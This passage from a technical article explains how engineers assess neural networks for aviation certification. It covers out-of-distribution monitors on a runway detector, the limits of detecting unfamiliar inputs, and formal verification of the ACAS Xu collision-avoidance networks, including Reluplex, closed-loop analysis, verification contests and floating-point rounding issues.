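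Together, the monitors stop about half of the errors by rejecting about 41% of all images, most of which the network had judged correctly. Rejecting the same share at random would have let through errors on about 12% of images, so the monitors do only slightly better than chance. The network's answers on the images they accept are hardly more reliable than its answers without the monitors.

The OOD monitor did better when the team deliberately degraded the images. In heavy simulated fog, it let through errors on 1.2% of images. But it rejected about 95% of the foggy images, although the network was still right on 71% of them. It also missed some kinds of degradation. With a moderate blur like that of frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the monitor let through errors on 32.7%.

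Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their approach, so better ones may well exist. They conclude that monitors of this kind still reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems.

### Familiar inputs, wrong answers

A better OOD monitor would solve only part of the problem, because a network can also be wrong about an image that looks ordinary. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues tested this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) by simulating a perfect OOD detector. They mixed small pictures of objects and house numbers with unfamiliar images. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could reject every one.

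A perfect detector of unfamiliar images typically let through more than 7% of the network's errors, even when the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object. It did worse when they were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to fool the network. One network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had been trained on, and no test of familiarity could reasonably reject those 127.

A network can also be right about unfamiliar data. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test pictures, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so a monitor that rejected all the brightened pictures would have discarded mostly correct answers. They argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many of the network's errors it catches, rather than by how well it recognises unfamiliar data. This is the right measure for safety because an unusual image does no harm if the network handles it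 correctly.

Recognising unfamiliar inputs also has theoretical limits. A detector normally learns from familiar examples alone, and those examples can fit different definitions of "unfamiliar". If every training image shows a dry runway, the detector can't tell from them whether a damp runway is an ordinary variation or something to reject. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input in general. This is true when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, and in some settings even when they don't.

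Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if a minimum distance always separates them from familiar ones. But the number of examples needed may depend on the unknown distribution, so nobody can set it in advance without a further assumption, such as a limit on how widely the familiar inputs vary.

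These results are less discouraging for a hazard such as a truck on the runway, which may look very different from anything in the training data, than for fog, which thickens gradually and leaves no gap between the last acceptable image and the first unacceptable one. No monitor could detect all unfamiliar inputs, but a standard could reasonably require monitors to detect particular conditions that developers have named and tested.

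### Narrowing the conditions and learning from service

The most practical response is to narrow the ODD, which leaves fewer combinations of conditions to cover. Developers can widen it as they collect more data. Cappi and colleagues limited theirs to fully visible runways with standard markings, in clear daylight, partly because their image generator could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. They later added a flight simulator that could produce both.

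But somebody has to keep the system within those limits. Position and attitude are easy to check with sensors already on the aircraft, and Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify monitors based on explicit rules. Weather is harder to check. The runway dataset does not record it, so their ODD monitor could not check whether the sky was clear. A landing aid that works only in clear daylight is also unavailable at night and in bad weather, when pilots are most likely to want help.

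Manufacturers can also collect data in service before anyone relies on the system, by running it silently and comparing its outputs with airport maps. If 20 aircraft each flew ten hours a day, with four-hour flights and two No Entry signs per flight (the averages that Pai assumes), they would encounter 15,000 signs in about five months. This would be far better evidence than simulated images because it would include real fog, dirty lenses and other conditions nobody thought to list. The main weakness is that the aircraft might pass the same few dozen signs repeatedly, so the results might not apply to an airline with different routes.

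At level C, the same fleet would need about four years to fly 300,000 hours. At level A, it would need about 41,000 years.

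## What formal verification has shown, and the case of ACAS Xu

Even a million test images leave some possible inputs untested. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a network's outputs satisfy a property for every input in a stated region. Researchers have often tried it on a set of small networks designed to prevent mid-air collisions.

### A lookup table turned into 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft and issues turn advisories to its own aircraft. Its designers computed the best advisory for a huge number of situations in advance and stored the results in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. The table could be too large for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 MB.

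The system uses seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It chooses one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

The researchers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores every advisory, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. The networks are an early research prototype, so a fault in them is not necessarily a fault in the lookup table.

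### How a verifier works

An engineer might require that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) defined this requirement precisely in *Reluplex*. It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft at 960 feet per second or more, and the aircraft itself is flying at 980 feet per second or more. Under those conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, because the networks output the option with the lowest score.

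A verifier searches that region for a counterexample, meaning an input for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

The hidden units make this difficult. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A verifier can split each unit into two cases, "on" (the output equals the weighted sum) and "off" (the output is zero). Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear equations, and standard methods can determine whether any input in the region violates the property.

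A network with two units is small enough to check by hand. Let the input *x* range from −1 to 2, the units be *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, *x* − 1), and the output be *y* = *a* − 2*b*. The property to check is that *y* never exceeds 1.2.

A quick method is to find bounds for each unit separately. Here *a* is at most 2 and *b* is at least 0, so *y* is at most 2. This is correct but too loose to prove the property, because *a* and *b* never take those values for the same *x*. The verifier therefore has to split the units:

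| Unit *a* | Unit *b* | Values of *x* | Output *y* | Highest *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | *x* | 1 |
| On | On | 1 to 2 | 2 − *x* | 1 |
| Off | On | None | – | – |

The output never exceeds 1, which proves the property for every *x* in the range. If the limit were 0.9, the second row would give a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.95.

Each unit can be on or off, so 300 units give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues made the search manageable by splitting as few units as possible into separate on and off cases. Their algorithm, Reluplex, lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them, and splits a unit only after it has needed five repairs. It also keeps tightening the bounds on the units' inputs, because a unit whose input can't be negative must be on and doesn't need splitting. Splitting about 10% of the units was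 often enough to settle the others.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most or all of the 45. Of the 171 checks, 130 produced a proof, 36 produced a counterexample and 5 ran out of time. Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks they tried in a total of just under eight hours. But it took 50 hours to prove that one network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

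All but one of the counterexamples violated the same property, which stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. The mistake was in the property, and a verifier cannot detect that kind of mistake. The remaining counterexample revealed a real disagreement with the lookup table. This disagreement had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

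Proof time also rose steeply with the size of the region. For one situation, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same when each input changes by up to 0.01. For changes of up to 0.1, it took four hours.

Verifiers have since improved so much that checking a single output of a network this small is no longer a serious obstacle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest that includes the ten ACAS Xu properties, now run as 186 checks. Three tools settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per check, including the five that Reluplex could not settle.

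### From one advisory to a whole encounter

An encounter can last more than two minutes, with a new advisory every second. Each turn changes the positions of the aircraft, and therefore the next inputs to the networks. A set of networks could satisfy all ten properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision through a series of individually reasonable turns. To rule this out, engineers need closed-loop verification, which analyses the networks together with the motion of the aircraft.

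Bak and Tran (2022) attempted this for the 45 networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately. Real conditions would be much worse, but under these assumptions neither sensor error nor a slow response could explain a failure.

They started from every possible collision, defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time to find the situations that could have led to each one. To keep the number of situations finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid and ran the networks on the rounded values. A path that led back beyond the system's range of about 10 nautical miles was a complete encounter ending in a collision.

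The search usually found such an encounter in less than a minute, and the collisions still happened when Bak and Tran replayed encounters without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder coming from behind, but the networks turned it back into the intruder's path. In another, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's relative angle passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to the network.

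Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found a collision with the original networks. The proof covers only the rounded system, so a manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the aircraft's software to rely on it. Bak and Tran think this could be attractive for certification, since the network would behave like a large lookup table.

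They also compared their method with random simulation. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were losing vertical separation, 21 million encounters produced about one collision, and none involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, so such testing would probably have missed the case at 964 feet per second.

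However, a counterexample shows only that a collision can happen. A system that causes a few rare collisions may still prevent many more, so engineers also need statistical evidence about how often each situation occurs.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoided following each encounter step by step. They started from rules for climbing and descending that earlier researchers had proved safe for encounters of any length, then used a verifier to check whether a network always chooses an advisory that the rules allow. If it does, the safety proof for the rules also applies to the network. A property of a single output can therefore establish safe flight if it comes from a proof about how the aircraft move.

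They applied this to related networks that give vertical advisories, each with 270 units. For intruders in level flight, they proved two of the eight networks safe, leaving aside "clear of conflict" advisories. Each of the other six had between about 5,000 and 49,000 separate regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network followed an advisory to climb with one to descend, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. When the intruder was also climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

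Sasaki and colleagues describe a separate 2026 contest for closed-loop verification, which covers networks that control moving systems. Four tools entered, compared with 13 in the main contest.

### Turning proofs into evidence for a regulator

A list of unsafe regions can be used to decide where not to trust the network. Teuber and colleagues suggest using theirs for retraining or for building a fallback controller. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues had already proposed combining networks with a conventional fallback for the horizontal system.

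This is a sensible design because it doesn't require the network to be right everywhere. The fallback, which engineers know how to assure, can take over wherever a proof fails. But it must be much smaller than the original table, or the networks save little memory. Camera systems often have no conventional solution to fall back on.

Proving that a network matches the table perfectly would not prove the network safe, because it would also reproduce the table's mistakes. Teuber and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found the original proposal for ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, to be unsafe.

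Gabreau and colleagues used the committee's emerging guidance to structure an assurance argument for ACAS Xu in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques: the ACAS-Xu experience* (2022). In this argument, evidence from each stage of development supports a claim about the system.

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), an earlier survey by Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues at Airbus and the University of Toulouse, gives formal methods a supporting role. It lists the ability to prove properties alongside robustness, explainability, data management and a sound development method.

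The helicopter weight estimator, which its developers assured under the committee's process, illustrates the limits of formal proof. A verifier could in principle prove that no intermediate calculation overflows, or that a tiny change in the inputs barely changes the output, but not that the average error is below 3%, because that depends on the helicopters' actual weights and how often each flight condition occurs.

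EASA and Collins Aerospace explored the use of proofs in a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), known as ForMuLA. Collins also contributed a realistic problem to the verification contest: three networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from a series of sensor readings. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property for them:

- **Robustness:** the estimate stays within limits when up to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
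- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the expected direction when certain readings rise or fall.
- **If-then:** if the readings are within given ranges, the estimate is within an expected range.

Seven tools settled all 62 checks in 2026, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. These checks are a good use of formal verification because engineers understand how components wear and can express some of that knowledge as formulas. Formal verification also helps with unintended behaviour by proving that a particular unwanted output cannot occur anywhere in a region of inputs, but only if someone has thought of that output beforehand.

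### When nobody can write the property

Camera-based systems are harder to verify formally. Vidot and colleagues point out that nobody can fully describe what a runway looks like in every kind of weather and light, which is why developers use millions of images. The requirement "If the image contains a runway, report a runway" is clear, but no formula defines which images it applies to.

Researchers usually prove the weaker property that the network's answer for one particular image stays the same if each pixel changes by no more than a small amount. This rules out some alarming failures, but if the answer for the original image is wrong, the proof shows only that the network will give the same wrong answer for similar images.

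In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) argue that formal verifiers are too slow for real aerospace models and accept too narrow a range of networks. They add that pixel noise is a poor model of changes in brightness, saturation or scale. They prefer to estimate the probability of failure statistically, which again raises the question of whether the test conditions represent flight.

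The objection about scale is now much weaker. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning tool in 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the contest's main track, or 94%. The problems included image networks with millions of parameters and transformers, a more complex type of network. The tools still had difficulty with some problems. For example, the best tool settled 160 of 200 checks of networks that classify small colour photographs within the time limit of 100 seconds each.

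The larger difficulty is the size of the input region that a proof covers. One of the contest's problems involves an indoor camera that moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Teuber and colleagues note that verifiers that check small changes around one input can sometimes handle networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Their own method covered the full range of inputs for level-flight encounters, on networks with 270 units.

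Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. In one pair of networks from the contest, the first was trained to tolerate changes of up to 0.8% of the brightness range in every pixel. It classified 84% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that the answer was correct and stable for 66%. The second was trained to tolerate changes of about 3%, though a cloud passing in front of the sun can easily cause larger ones. For this network, the two figures fell to 57% and 35%.

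A more promising reply is to describe the region in terms of the aircraft's situation instead of pixels. In another contest problem, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Researchers connected it to a second network that generates those images from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and engineers can state the property in terms they understand. But the proof applies to generated images, so someone still has to show that real ones are similar enough.

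### Whether the proof applies to the network on board

Verifiers are complicated programs and make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. The count may miss some errors, because the organisers don't generally know the right answers and may not notice a false proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers have added problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples to catch more false proofs.

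In certification, a tool whose results replace other checks normally needs its own approval. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave no incorrect answers in the main track, but approval could be difficult because its developers built it in two months using an AI coding assistant. One solution is for verifiers to output each proof in a form that a much simpler program can check, so that regulators need to trust only the checker. Katz and colleagues suggested this in 2017, and it is now a long-term goal of the contest's organisers.

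A subtler problem is that many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, while the aircraft's computer rounds after every operation. Reluplex also rounded its own calculations to save time, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee a correct result.

The contest had to change its rules in 2026 because of this. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. Now a counterexample's input must be strictly within the region, and a counterexample that works only with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

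Some verifiers account for rounding directly. PyRAT, which came third, is designed to do so when it runs on an ordinary processor. But its results would apply to an aircraft only if the aircraft's computer rounded in a way the analysis covers. Making the deployed network match the trained one exactly, as the weight-estimator team did, does not help if the proof describes an idealised network that differs from both.

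Engineers can also leave a margin for rounding error. Suppose a verifier proves that the score for "clear of conflict" is always at least *m* above the lowest score in a region, and rounding changes each score by at most *d*. In the worst case, the "clear of conflict" score falls by *d* and the lowest score rises by *d*, so "clear of conflict" still cannot be selected if *m* is greater than 2*d*. The proof holds on the aircraft only if *d* is a limit for every input in the region, not just the largest difference seen in tests.
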